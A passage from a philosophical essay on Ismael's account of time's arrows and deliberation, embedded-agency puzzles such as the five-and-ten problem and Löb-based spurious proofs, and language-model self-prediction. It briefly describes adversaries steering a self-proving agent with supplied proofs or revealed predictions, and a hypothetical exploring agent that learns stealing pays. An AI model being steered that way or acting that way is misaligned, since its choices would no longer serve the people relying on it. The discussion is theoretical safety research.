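2. *The Statistical Postulate.* Given a system's macrostate, the probability that its microstate lies in some part of the corresponding region of phase space is proportional to the volume of that part.
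3. *The Past Hypothesis.* The universe was in a state of very low entropy in the distant past.

The first two are enough to predict that footprints fade, but without the third they give absurd results about the past. Suppose that every minute the wind moves one randomly chosen grain to the other side of our twelve-grain print, and that two grains are now in the hollow and ten on the ridge. The chance that the hollow will hold three grains a minute from now is therefore 10/12.

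What about a minute ago? There must have been either three grains in the hollow or one. If every arrangement was equally likely then, we have to compare 220 arrangements with three grains in the hollow, each with a 3/12 chance of losing one, and 12 arrangements with one grain there, each with an 11/12 chance of gaining another:

220 × 3/12 = 55

12 × 11/12 = 11

The hollow is therefore five times as likely to have held more sand a minute ago as to have held less. By this reasoning, the wind probably carved the footprint out of level sand, and nobody ever stepped there. The same is true of real sand and Newton's laws. If we start from the present macrostate and use only the first two ingredients, we conclude that entropy almost certainly rises towards the past as well as towards the future.

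Now suppose we also know that the print was fresh two minutes ago, with all twelve grains on the ridge. Then exactly one grain was in the hollow a minute ago, and the print has been filling in ever since. The Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a low-entropy state, is the same kind of condition applied to the whole universe. If we hold that beginning fixed, a footprint is a record of a foot, and tracks in the snow show which way a skier went. We have no such condition to hold fixed for the universe's final state, so the snow doesn't show which way a skier will go in the next ten minutes.

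Philosophers disagree about the details, and some would apply the account to isolated systems within the universe instead of to the whole. Ismael says that her argument needs only an environment full of information about its macroscopic past, and that any adequate account must provide one. Adlam (2026), in *Disappearing without a trace*, argues that the physicist Adrian Kent's interpretation of quantum mechanics could explain the asymmetries of entropy and of records without a special initial state. If it can, Ismael could replace the Past Hypothesis with Kent's physics and keep the rest of her derivation.

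### Deriving the practical arrow

Imagine Mara standing at the edge of a smooth stretch of wet sand, wondering whether to walk across it. To find out what her choice would do to the future, we start from what she can observe, use the Statistical Postulate to assign probabilities to the microstates that fit it, and suppose that she walks. Then we use the laws to work out what happens next. We do the same supposing that she stays where she is, and compare the results. With invented figures:

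P(footprints at noon | smooth sand now, Mara walks) = 0.98

P(footprints at noon | smooth sand now, Mara stays) = 0.01

This calculation describes the physics that makes Mara's ordinary expectations reliable, though nobody does it while walking on a beach. Her footprints will be records of her walk, so the same physics that lets people read old records lets her foresee the ones she is about to make. This is why Ismael calls the practical arrow "the flip side" of the asymmetry in what we know. If Mara dug a ditch or built a house, it would last longer than footprints, but it would be a trace in the same sense.

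Ismael asks only how probable various events are, given each of Mara's possible acts. She doesn't assume that causes come before their effects, or claim anything about what would have happened if Mara had acted differently.

Ismael adds the other half of the derivation in her 2025 response. Suppose we want to know whether Mara's choice makes a difference to whether her brother Tom crossed the same beach at dawn. We start again from what she can observe, suppose that she walks, and work backwards, holding the low-entropy beginning fixed. Then we repeat the calculation supposing that she stays. If the probability that Tom walked is the same both times, her choice makes no difference to it.

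It might seem that the probability has to change. Say that Tom and Mara both tend to go walking after a bad night's sleep. Out of 100 mornings, Tom walks on 50. Mara walks later on 40 of those 50, but on only 20 of the others. For someone with no other information,

P(Tom walked | Mara walks) = 40/60 ≈ 0.67

P(Tom walked | Mara stays) = 10/40 = 0.25

But if Tom's footprints are there in the sand, and nothing else could have made them, then

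P(Tom walked | his footprints, Mara walks) = P(Tom walked | his footprints, Mara stays) = 1

The footprints screen off Tom's walk from Mara's choice, even if she never looks at them. Ismael requires only that some physically possible measurement could recover the information, so if the tide has washed the footprints away, the sand in Tom's shoes might be enough. Tomorrow's walks have left no such traces on today's beach, so nothing screens them off from what Mara decides today.

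### Is the barrier complete?

Ismael calls her derivation a sketch and leaves open whether records block influence on the past completely or only for all practical purposes. The beach example suggests that they don't block it completely.

Suppose Tom's footprints are less reliable. We find prints like his on 95% of the mornings when he walked and on 2% of the mornings when he didn't, because other people wear the same shoes. On mornings when we find them, the probability that he walked is about 99% if Mara walks and about 94% if she stays. A single imperfect record therefore weakens the connection between her act and the past but doesn't remove it. Ismael's claim that any trace is enough to remove it, however insignificant, seems too strong unless the trace shows for certain what happened. In practice, most events leave many traces, which together can reduce the connection to almost nothing.

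The connection can be strong if Mara's act is the only surviving trace. Perhaps as a small child she saw Tom take a certain path across the dunes, and although she has forgotten this, it left her with a liking for that path. If every other sign of his walk is gone, her taking the path today makes it more likely that he once took it too.

Albert and Fernandes explain the direction of influence by asking what would have been different if someone had acted differently. In a note to her response, Ismael says this exposes them to counterexamples in which a past fact depends, in a fragile way, on what an agent does now. She thinks her own version is less vulnerable because she works only with probabilities. She may be right, but the case of the path through the dunes is a problem for probabilities too.

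Determinism creates a further kind of dependence, which no record can remove. Whether Mara walks or stays, the exact microstate of the world at dawn must have been one that leads to that choice, so the two choices require different microstates. The *macrostate* at dawn can still be the same in both cases, with the same tide and the same Tom, because it includes a huge number of microstates, some leading to each choice. The two pasts might differ only in how some molecules were moving.

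Ismael relies on this dependence when she denies that the past is entirely outside our control, but it hardly seems like control. Mara can't pick which molecules will have moved differently, check whether they did, or use them to get anything she wants, though she can do all three with her footprints. The barrier protects the parts of the past that people remember and care about, which is enough to explain why trying to change the past is pointless. But it also means that a defender of the consequence argument gives up very little by admitting that the microscopic past depends on what we do.

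### Observers who never act

Price thinks that Ismael's lead article explains why we can affect the future but not why we can't affect the past. He thinks she has left out the agent's own direction in time. He wrote before she had published the backward half of the derivation, but his objection doesn't depend on that half being missing.

Price first separates agents from observers, using the angels in Wim Wenders's film *Wings of Desire*. In his version, the angels have no preferences about the material world and only catalogue what happens in it. Next, each angel sits on the shoulder of one Berliner and tries to predict what that person will do. Then the predictions unsettle the Berliners in ways the angels can't foresee, so some predictions undermine themselves. Finally, he imagines a mind related to its own body as an angel is to its Berliner. This mind represents itself, and its predictions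 interfere with what it predicts, but it never decides anything.

Such a mind could do the first part of Ismael's derivation, working out that if its body crosses a beach, there will be footprints. But it couldn't choose to cross the beach in order to leave them, and Price thinks it would have no sense of controlling the future. When we inquire, we try to fit our beliefs to the world, and when we decide, we try to fit the world to what we want. Ismael accepts that an observer is still only inquiring, however much it learns about itself.

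The more serious disagreement is about the past. Physics connects an act to earlier events as well as later ones, so why shouldn't an agent act for the sake of something earlier? In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey observed that a person's act can be a sign of the past to other people, or to herself later, but that to her, as she chooses, the choice is irrelevant to anything that has already happened.

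In Price's example, a taste for a particular kind of doughnut shows that somebody grew up in Berlin. An angel in love with a woman might hope to see her choose one, because he would like her to be from Berlin. It would make no sense for her to choose one in order to have grown up there, even if she had forgotten where she grew up. If she chose it for that reason, her choice would no longer be a reliable sign of her childhood.

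If parents decide to bring up a child in Berlin, a craving for doughnuts tends to follow. But if an experimenter produces the craving in an adult, we have no reason to expect that the adult grew up in Berlin, because the experimenter's action has replaced the usual cause. According to Price, our actions break connections with earlier events in this way because we deliberate before we act. An agent that deliberated in the opposite temporal direction would break connections with later events instead.

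Price supports this with an imagined world, borrowed from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which entropy decreases. In it, a sapling shrinks to a pip, an apple forms around the pip, and the apple rolls along the ground and leaps up to a branch. Price imagines agents like us acting on such a world through a computer simulation. They would still affect what lay ahead of them as they deliberated, even though entropy in the simulated world was falling in that direction. So the practical arrow and the thermodynamic arrow can point in opposite directions. Ismael takes Price to be saying that "the future" *means* the direction in which we deliberate, which would make it true by definition that we can't affect the past.

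### Why deliberation and entropy point the same way

Ismael is agnostic about what "the future" means and isn't sure that much depends on it. She objects to imagining a ready-made agent plugged into a world from outside. Real agents are physical systems, and she gives two reasons why they deliberate in the direction in which entropy increases, a connection she calls "physical not conceptual". First, any system that gathers and uses information has to take in energy and give off heat, which it can do only in that direction. Second, deliberation evolved to exploit records, which exist because entropy increases in that direction.

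Shrapnel, Evans and Milburn (2023) describe a machine that has this connection in *Stepping down from mere appearance*, a commentary on her article. They model an agent as a device kept running by heat flowing from something hot to something cold. The device has actuators that act on the world, sensors that respond to it, and a learning machine that links the two.

When the imagined device on the beach presses a metal foot into the sand, the movement does work on the sand and, in parallel, on the learning machine, which simulates what the sensors should register. The device compares this simulation with the actual sensor readings. If the two differ by much, the learning machine changes its internal settings before the next press. A suitable learning machine will gradually make fewer errors and so waste less energy. Its settings then amount to a causal model of what happens when the device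 acts, covering only the parts of the world the device can act on and sense.

To learn, the device has to match each sensor reading to the action it goes with. Shrapnel and colleagues argue that this matching puts the readings in a temporal order, so the actuator serves as a kind of clock. The device needs no other clock and would learn just as well if it acted at random times. Its thermodynamic, causal and temporal arrows point the same way because the same flow of heat drives its acting, sensing and learning.

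This design is theoretical, and Shrapnel and colleagues don't claim that it captures what a human agent is. But it shows how the arrows could line up without anyone stipulating that they do, which supports Ismael's reply. Price can accept all this. He agrees that our direction as agents no doubt reflects the thermodynamic one, and that the match is therefore no accident.

Price still seems to be right that the agent's own direction in time is part of the explanation. Suppose Mara's liking for the path through the dunes is the only trace of Tom's walk. Then no record shields the past from her act. It is still pointless for her to take the path *so that* Tom will have taken it, because a choice made for that reason would not be a sign of what he did. Price's point is therefore needed in the cases that Ismael's appeal to records doesn't cover. Ismael accepted some of it after corresponding with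 him, and she agrees that people shouldn't project their inner arrow of time onto the world. She also accepts that influence may run in both directions at the quantum level.

### Agents who leave each other messages

So far we have considered one agent with one direction in time. According to Ismael, Adlam doubts in her commentary that increasing entropy guarantees even that an agent will keep the same direction throughout her life, let alone that agents far apart will share the same direction.

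Suppose Mara met a stranger on the beach who faced the other way in time and remembered what she calls tomorrow. He could write in the sand whether she was going to walk, and she could read it and do the opposite. To exclude such loops, Adlam proposes a rule that the output of a process can serve as input only to processes that face the same way in time. Without this rule, she argues, a process that swaps 0 and 1 could take its own output as its input, which leads to the same contradiction as entering a correct prediction into the box with two lights. She concludes that agents who exchange information must face the same way in time, so interference among many agents can provide an order in time for all of them.

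Ismael accepts the conclusion but thinks that breaking the rule, like time travel, would lead to strange coincidences rather than contradictions. A wave could always wash away the stranger's message before Mara read it. This weakens Adlam's argument a little, because a world with agents facing both ways would then be very odd but not impossible.

### The feeling that time passes

All this might explain why people can't change the past without explaining why time seems to flow. In *The Flow of time*, Hoerl (2023) distinguishes two views about where the idea of flow comes from. Empiricists trace it to perception or introspection, while rationalists think it is part of having a conscious point of view at all. Hoerl finds elements of the rationalist view in Ismael's work. Ismael is puzzled by this label because she can conceive of a conscious being with no awareness of time passing. She claims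 only that a system that uses stored information about time to guide its actions can't think of its future as already there to be known.

Hoerl mainly doubts that limits on prediction are the right starting point. He suggests that agents think of the future as open because there are things they can bring into existence, and of the past as fixed because, once they have done so, nothing can undo it. Ismael writes that people choose actions with the records they will leave in mind, but someone planning the perfect crime hopes to leave none. Hoerl also quotes Dryden's version of an ode by Horace, in which a happy man reflects that not even heaven has power over the past and that he has had his hour. Mara might enjoy her walk in the same way, knowing that the tide will remove every footprint. These examples are a good correction to Ismael's description of people's aims, but they don't undermine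 Ismael's derivation, because Mara's choice also affects the probability of the walk itself.

Hoerl thinks that if agents can't help seeing the future as coming into being, they can't coherently dismiss this as a mere matter of perspective, since making that judgement is itself something an agent does. Ismael replies that only the agent's perspective changes, and gives her breakfast on New Year's Day as an example. Her reply seems sufficient, because people also can't stop thinking of where they are as "here", yet they understand that this is a matter of perspective.

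Braddon-Mitchell and Miller raise a different difficulty. The past and the future seem different in kind to us, but the Past Hypothesis implies only that there are many more records of the past than equally informative signs of the future. This difference of degree would allow for creatures who seemed to remember both the past and the future, but remembered more of the past.

Interference helps explain the asymmetry between past and future, because an agent can act to defeat a prediction but not a correct account of what has already happened. But interference can explain only so much, since in cases like Pippa's, a guess about one's own decision doesn't disturb it. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller say Ismael's account begins an explanation that psychology and neuroscience will have to complete. They also note that people differ in how far they agree that time seems to pass.

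Ismael agrees that interference isn't a complete explanation. But her derivation does show that the past and future differ much more sharply in what Mara can do to them than in what she knows about them, since Mara can leave footprints on tomorrow's beach but not on yesterday's. Neither the footprints nor the entropy of the sand explains why this difference should feel like the passing of time.

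## What goes wrong when an artificial agent proves things about its own choice?

A machine can have trouble predicting itself whether or not it feels time pass. In the opening of "The Open Universe", Ismael imagines engineers building a computer that stores every known fact and displays the answer to any factual question. Somebody then asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Whichever of "yes" or "no" it displays, the other was the correct answer.

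She thinks that people trying to program an artificial general intelligence, a system with broad knowledge and the ability to model the world, can't avoid such problems. They have no good reason to ban the question, since another computer could answer it correctly, and so could this one a minute later. If they left that one fact out of the database, they would also have to leave out any camera recording of the word on the screen and anything a visitor told friends about it, with no obvious place to stop.

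This is a fault in a machine that only stores facts, but Ismael thinks it is an advantage in one that acts on what it knows. In a note to her 2019 paper, she describes a robot that has to move around without being hit. To predict whether an approaching object will hit it, the robot must predict its own movements, which depend on its choices. It should therefore make the choices least likely to end in a collision.

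Another note refers readers interested in building AI to two papers, one on realistic world models and one on self-reference, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI safety. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019), by two researchers at the same institute, gives an example much like Ismael's computer, in which a construction team looks at a map of the road it is building and then builds the road so as to make the map wrong. It also discusses the five-and-ten problem, in which a machine makes a bad choice because it proves something true about itself. Ismael doesn't discuss that problem in either paper, so its bearing on her account has to be inferred.

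### Five dollars or ten

A machine must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants only money, so it should take the $10. But suppose it can read its own program and work out what that program will do. Demski and Garrabrant contrast such a machine with someone playing a video game, who is outside the game and can consider what each button would do. For the machine, which bill it takes is one more fact about the world. It will take only one, so it is unclear what it should suppose about taking the other.

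Conditional probability doesn't settle this. To work out what the $10 would bring, the machine needs

P(outcome | takes $10) = P(outcome and takes $10) / P(takes $10)

If it is certain that it won't take the $10, this is 0/0, which has no value.

Logic does give an answer, but it can be a bad one. Suppose the machine follows this program:

1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "If I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
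2. If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

The machine can also read a second program, which describes the world and pays the machine whatever amount it takes. If the machine searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, though we might expect the search to fail and the machine to take the $10 as a result.

The trouble starts with the word "if". In the logic of these proofs, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. When the first part is false, the whole statement is true, whatever the second part is. Now consider this statement:

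P: If the machine takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0.

| What the machine does | "If it takes $5, it gets $5" | "If it takes $10, it gets $0" | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes $5 and gets $5 | True | True, because it doesn't take $10 | True |
| Takes $10 and gets $10 | True, because it doesn't take $5 | False | False |

In this world, P is true exactly when the machine takes the $5, although it looks like a comparison of the two bills. If the machine takes the $5, the statement "If it takes $10, it gets a million dollars" is just as true.

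Philosophers have a similar problem with suppositions about the impossible. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives the example of two claims, that if whales were fish, their behaviour would be different, and that if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it is. The standard theory makes both claims true, though they seem to conflict, because whales presumably couldn't have been fish. Once the machine's program fixes that it takes the $5, supposing that the same program takes the $10 is like supposing that 2 plus 2 is 5.

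### How the wrong answer proves itself

The table shows that P is true if the machine takes the $5, but not that the machine can find a proof of P beforehand. For that we need a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P has a proof". Löb's theorem says:

If a system of arithmetic can prove □P → P, then it can prove P.

An article in Inference explains why this is surprising. If the system's axioms are sound, everything it can prove is true, so □P → P is true for every statement P. But the system can prove □P → P only when it can prove P itself.

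The machine can establish □P → P by reading the two programs:

1. Suppose P has a proof that is short enough for the search to find.
2. The machine will find that proof, or another one in which x is greater than y, and take the $5.
3. If it takes the $5, P is true.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
6. The machine finds a proof and takes the $5.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, an online post, lists similar steps and raises doubts about whether the argument is valid. The second step is the most open to doubt. There, the machine has to prove that finding a proof of P would make it take the $5. It can prove this without first proving that its own reasoning is reliable, because its program contains that instruction.

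The fifth step also needs care because the machine has limited time and Löb's theorem doesn't limit the length of the proof. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gave a version of the theorem for systems with limited memory and speed. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) obtains a version from a weaker assumption about how long it takes to check a proof. So the problem can arise even with limited computing power, but only if the machine searches long enough to find the proof.

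Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012) had already discussed such proofs for updateless decision theory (UDT), under which agents should do what their earlier selves would have committed to doing.

This is more than a programming slip, because every step is valid and the machine believes nothing false. Further thought won't correct the choice, and neither will experience, because the machine never takes the $10 and so never observes what it pays. In this program, finding a proof can lead only to the $5, but removing that bias doesn't always fix the problem. Suppose the machine instead looks for any proof of what the two acts pay, starting with the shortest, and takes the act shown to pay more. It will take the $10, because the proof that calculates the payoffs directly is very short. But if the world pays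 the same amounts by a more complicated calculation, that proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the machine finds the spurious one first.

An adversary could exploit this. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that a machine that acts on proofs about its own behaviour could be led to do anything, whether it finds a proof itself or someone else supplies one.

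### Is the machine making a decision?

Proving P leads the machine to make P true. This is positive interference, as when Omar affirms that he is deciding to have the operation. Neither Omar nor the machine can be wrong about which option they are choosing.

But Omar compares what the operation and the medicine would do for him, while the machine only seems to compare the two bills. It compares the $5 with the $0 it has proved it would get for taking the $10, and it can prove this only because it isn't going to take the $10. The insomniac would gladly give up his belief that he won't sleep, but the machine treats P as a good reason to take the $5.

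This is a problem for Ismael's idea that an agent that can't be wrong about its decision may pick the answer whose effects it prefers. The machine is right about its decision and prefers more money to less, but it makes a mistake about what the other acts would bring. An agent's inability to be wrong about which act it is choosing doesn't prevent this kind of mistake.

Ismael's method gives the effects of each act in the beach example only because what Mara can observe leaves some probability for both walking and staying. If she knew the exact state of every particle and could calculate what she would do, one option would have probability 0, and calculating its effects would require dividing by zero. People never have that much information, but Ismael allows her chess program full information about its own state. If the program used that information to work out its move before comparing the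 options, it could face the same problem as the machine.

Proofs that make themselves true can also be useful. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies programs that play this game and can read each other's code. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that the programs don't have to check that they are copies of each other, and that neither can be exploited.

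The fault in the five-and-ten problem is therefore that the machine uses its proof to evaluate something that won't happen, not that the proof fulfils itself. The cooperating programs instead use their proof to learn what will happen.

### Defying the proof

One remedy, which researchers call "playing chicken", is to have the machine act against proofs about its own choice. Before comparing the bills, it looks for a proof that it won't take one of them, and if it finds such a proof, it takes that bill. According to *Achilles Heels*, an agent can avoid spurious proofs only if it would act against any proof that it will take a given action.

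This blocks the argument at its second step. The machine could quickly turn a proof of P into a proof that it won't take the $10. It would then take the $10, which would make P false. A proof of P would no longer make P true, so Löb's theorem wouldn't apply. As long as the machine's logic proves only truths, it never finds a proof that it won't take a particular bill, so it never has to take a bill because of such a proof.

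The machine now treats proofs about itself much as the box with two lights treats predictions, which protects it from manipulation. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent does what a predictor says it will do, the predictor can control it by choosing which prediction to reveal.

Ismael's account doesn't require this much defiance, since Omar can go along with a correct prediction. The contrary machine would have to defy even a proof that it was about to do the best thing, so it can't use proofs to foresee its own choices. That could be a drawback if it had to make plans or promises.

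In a puzzle called Troll Bridge, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a stupid reason, such as a special exception in its program. Both sides in the discussion of AI researcher Jessica Taylor's post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* accept that the puzzle is a problem for playing chicken.

We could also give the machine a weaker logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to self-referential sentences and three assumptions. Roughly, an agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes whatever its logic proves. Many standard models of knowledge and belief make all three assumptions. The paper proposes two logics that avoid the theorem. However, the assumptions hold for proofs in ordinary arithmetic, so a machine using either logic would have to give up some ordinary reasoning about its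 own proofs.

### Uncertainty and forced exploration

Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty about its own choice doesn't free a machine from the problem. The uncertainty makes the division possible, but it doesn't make the result sensible. They are replying to the common suggestion that real machines escape the problem because they can't be certain what they will do, since even a machine that knows its program perfectly might have a hardware fault.

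In one example, a robot nearly always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would also make it malfunction in many other ways. Suppose the left path is worth 5, and the right path is worth 10 to a working robot but −100 to a damaged one. Because going right is a sure sign of damage, the robot values the right path at −100 and always goes left.

But going right doesn't *cause* the damage, any more than bad breath causes cancer. If somebody intervened to send the robot right, and the chance of damage was one in a million, the value would be

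0.999999 × 10 + 0.000001 × (−100) ≈ 9.9999

The robot has therefore learned what going right is a sign of, when it needed to know what going right would do.

Another remedy is forced exploration, in which the machine occasionally tries something it wouldn't otherwise choose. If it chooses between the bills a thousand times and switches at random 1% of the time, it will take the $10 about ten times and see that it gets $10. It must not be able to predict when it will switch, or it could treat those rounds as special and learn nothing about the rest.

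Random exploration works only if the machine faces many similar choices, but Omar decides only once whether to have his operation. Exploration also makes the machine try bad options, and it can still mislead because an act may have different effects when nobody expects it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's code. If the agent steals once as a random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee it, or may see no point in punishing a one-off event, so the agent learns that stealing is beneficial. If the agent then makes stealing part of its normal behaviour, the interviewer will see that it is untrustworthy and not hire it.

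### Treating the act as a free variable

The remedy closest to Ismael's account is in her 2019 paper. She suggests that an agent treat its decision as a free variable, decide what to do, and then work out what to expect given that decision. For the machine, this means setting aside the program that controls its choice and trying each act in the program that describes the world:

take $5 → get $5

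take $10 → get $10

It takes the $10. No spurious proof gets in, because nothing in the calculation depends on which bill the machine is going to take.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* includes a discussion of a similar solution, in which the part of the agent that looks for proofs doesn't have the agent's program among its axioms. One participant says this seems to work by bringing back a "cartesian barrier" between the decision process and everything else, a term that refers to Descartes's separation of mind and matter.

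Ismael's whole argument starts from the fact that agents are part of the world, which might seem to rule this out, but she can say that the barrier exists only in the model the agent uses to choose, like Mara's narrow model at breakfast. Ismael also says that her suggestion is only a start. Someone who would like to exercise five days a week but knows she is more likely to stick to three should take that into account when she plans. An agent can therefore use facts about its own reliability without first working out which option it will choose.

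An agent that treats its own act as free can do worse when something else in the world runs the same program. In one of Taylor's examples, two identical computers each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 10 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. If a computer treats its own act as free and holds the other's fixed, defecting adds 1 whatever the other does. Both computers therefore defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 10 each by cooperating. A computer that took their shared program into account could work out that the other would make the same choice.

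This result is acceptable under causal decision theory, but Taylor thinks the computers should cooperate. Ismael's advice to treat the decision as a free variable doesn't settle this, because we still have to decide what else varies with it. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent controls its exact copies completely and similar agents partly, but ask how that would work.

They also observe that a free variable is easy to find from outside. When we describe a decision problem and ask which agent would do well in it, we have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and that division is most of what we need to find the variable. A machine made of the same kinds of parts as its surroundings has to find the division for itself. Ismael's causal bottleneck suggests where to look, since influences from the past reach the act through the decision. But she doesn't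 give a procedure a machine could follow to find it.

### Starting from the agent

Taylor has proposed taking agency as basic, in what she calls a "critical agential" account. Decision theories usually use physics to work out the consequences of acts, and then define an agent as something that chooses acts for their consequences. Taylor instead begins with an agent that can observe, think and act. On this account, the claim that a match will light if somebody strikes it gets its meaning from the fact that an agent could strike the match and see it fail to light. The laws of physics are further claims that agents could refute by acting and observing.

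On this account, "I will take the $5" can't be a law for the agent, because the agent could refute it by taking the $10. The same goes for any prediction of its choice that it can calculate before choosing. But an agent can consistently believe that it runs on a certain computer and always does what that computer does. To refute this, it would have to calculate what the computer will do at noon and then do something else. If it does run on that computer, it can't finish the calculation until after noon. A faster computer that tried to tell it the answer earlier would face the same difficulty as the oracle with the box. Taylor concludes that free will and determinism can be compatible because agents don't know their acts before they choose them.

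One critic objected that if determinism is true, the agent's later choice is already determined, so the agent is wrong to think otherwise. Taylor replied that the answer depends on one's position in time, much as Ismael says about her breakfast on New Year's Day. The comparison with Ismael is an inference, since Taylor compares her account with those of Pearl and the writer Gary Drescher. Ismael starts from physical laws and a low-entropy past and asks how a decision-maker could be part of such a world, whereas Taylor assumes that the agent can act, so she can't use her account to explain what gives it that ability.

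Starting from agency doesn't get rid of the five-and-ten problem either. Taylor first argued that the agent would take the $10 because it would believe, from the problem description, that doing so pays $10. She later added a note that her method allows spurious proofs by default, though playing chicken can prevent them.

*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* favours another solution. Suppose a robot reads its program, A, and takes the $5, as A requires. To work out what would have happened if it had taken the $10, it should suppose that it had a different program, B, and would have read B instead. A proof that program A takes the $5 then has no bearing on what a robot with program B would get for taking the $10. This supposition also requires a different past, because the programmers would have had to write a different program. Ismael similarly says that a different decision by a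 person would have required a slightly different past.

A commenter on Taylor's post objects that this could lead the robot to consider very strange worlds. Suppose it has learned from many trials that the left path always pays 10, while the right path would pay only 5. After all that experience, a robot might be likely to go right only in an unusual world where the right path pays 100. If our robot judged the right path by that world, it would go right and get 5. Taylor replies that it would be stranger still to suppose that a program that always picks the best option would go right, though she admits that her theory isn't fully worked out. On Ismael's approach, the robot would vary its choice while holding the payments fixed, so it would go left.

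## How do trained AI models handle predictions about themselves?

The machine in the five-and-ten problem goes wrong by reading its own program, but most current AI systems don't choose that way. A language model learns from large amounts of text to estimate which word is likely to come next. To write something, it picks a word according to those estimates, adds it to the text and repeats. Its prediction therefore helps to make itself true, like the answer a computer displays when asked which word is about to appear on its screen. But the model learned mostly from human writing, and it can make mistakes if it treats its own words as if a person had written them.

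### Taking one's own choice as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this mistake with a game, simplified here to two doors. A prize is equally likely to be behind the left or right door. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the correct door. A model learns from records of many rounds, which show the door the expert opened and what was behind it, but not what the expert knew beforehand. The model learns that the expert opens each door half the time and always wins.

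This is a good model of the expert. When the expert picks left, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize left | expert picks left) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

Now the model has to play, with no information about where the prize is. It imitates the expert by picking at random, and picks left. If it treats this as another of the expert's picks, it becomes certain that the prize is on the left. Had it picked right, it would have become equally certain that the prize was on the right. To avoid the mistake, it should treat its pick as an intervention. The prize didn't influence the pick, so the pick says nothing about the prize:

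P(prize left | do(pick left)) = ½

The woman in Price's doughnut example would make the same mistake if she took her choice as proof that she grew up in Berlin. The right answer also depends on the direction of influence. If a host waits for the model's pick and then puts the prize behind that door, picking left does guarantee that the prize will be on the left.

The error can survive bad results. In another of Ortega and colleagues' examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A slightly unreliable expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that doesn't know which machine is best starts with a probability of 20% for each, so the odds on machine 3 are 1 to 4. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide those odds by three. But if the imitator also counts its own pick as evidence, it first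 multiplies them by six, because the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best:

pick counted as evidence: ¼ × 6 × ⅓ = ½, a probability of about 33%

pick treated as an intervention: ¼ × ⅓ = 1/12, a probability of about 8%

The first imitator loses and becomes *more* confident in machine 3. In one simulated run of 20 rounds, this kind of imitator played a bad machine 19 times and won only five rounds. It settled on a bad machine in two of its three runs. In all three runs where the imitator treated its picks as interventions, it ended up playing mostly the best machine.

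Chatbots could make this mistake too. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food restaurant's chatbot that keeps saying cheeseburgers are on the menu after the customer has told it that the menu is tacos. Its earlier sentence is still in the text it is continuing, so it treats that sentence as if it came from someone who had seen the menu. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) calls such errors auto-suggestive delusions, and gives the example of a model that imitates a successful stock trader without having the trader's private information. Every trade in the records made money, so the model predicts a profit from whatever trade it makes.

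The mistake matters less when the model has other good evidence about the hidden fact, such as the menu itself. Training can also remove the mistake if an expert is available to say, after the model acts, what she would have done in its place. The training then adjusts the model towards her action rather than its own. Ortega and colleagues left open how to remove the mistake using only old records.

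These results support Ismael's advice that an agent should treat its decision as a free variable. However, the imitator draws its false conclusion after picking a door. The example doesn't show what would happen if the model received a prediction of its pick beforehand, which is the case Ismael's argument is about.

### Do language models predict themselves better than others can?

Many researchers have tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour, usually to find out whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. In a 2024 experiment, Binder and colleagues gave models extra training on questions about themselves, such as what the second character of their output would be in response to a given prompt. The models predicted their own answers better than other models trained on the same facts about the first models'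 behaviour.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model may predict itself well without privileged access, just by answering as it normally would, because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. A fair comparison needs a second model that is almost the same, so they tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. They measured how probable each model made one sentence compared with another, and separately asked it which sentence was better English. After they allowed for how similar two models were, a model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. These models had no special training in self-prediction, so the result doesn't refute Binder and colleagues'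 finding, but it offers another explanation for it.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, did find an advantage without special training. In one task, a model had to predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, in its answer to a prompt. Ten models scored between 38% and 60%. In another task, a model reasoned through an ethical dilemma ten times, and the researchers recorded how often it chose each option. They then asked it to predict its choice without reasoning first. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to the choices it made after reasoning than were the answers it gave to the dilemmas without reasoning. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference that large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. But the other models weren't very similar to the ones they predicted, so Song and colleagues'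 explanation could apply here too.

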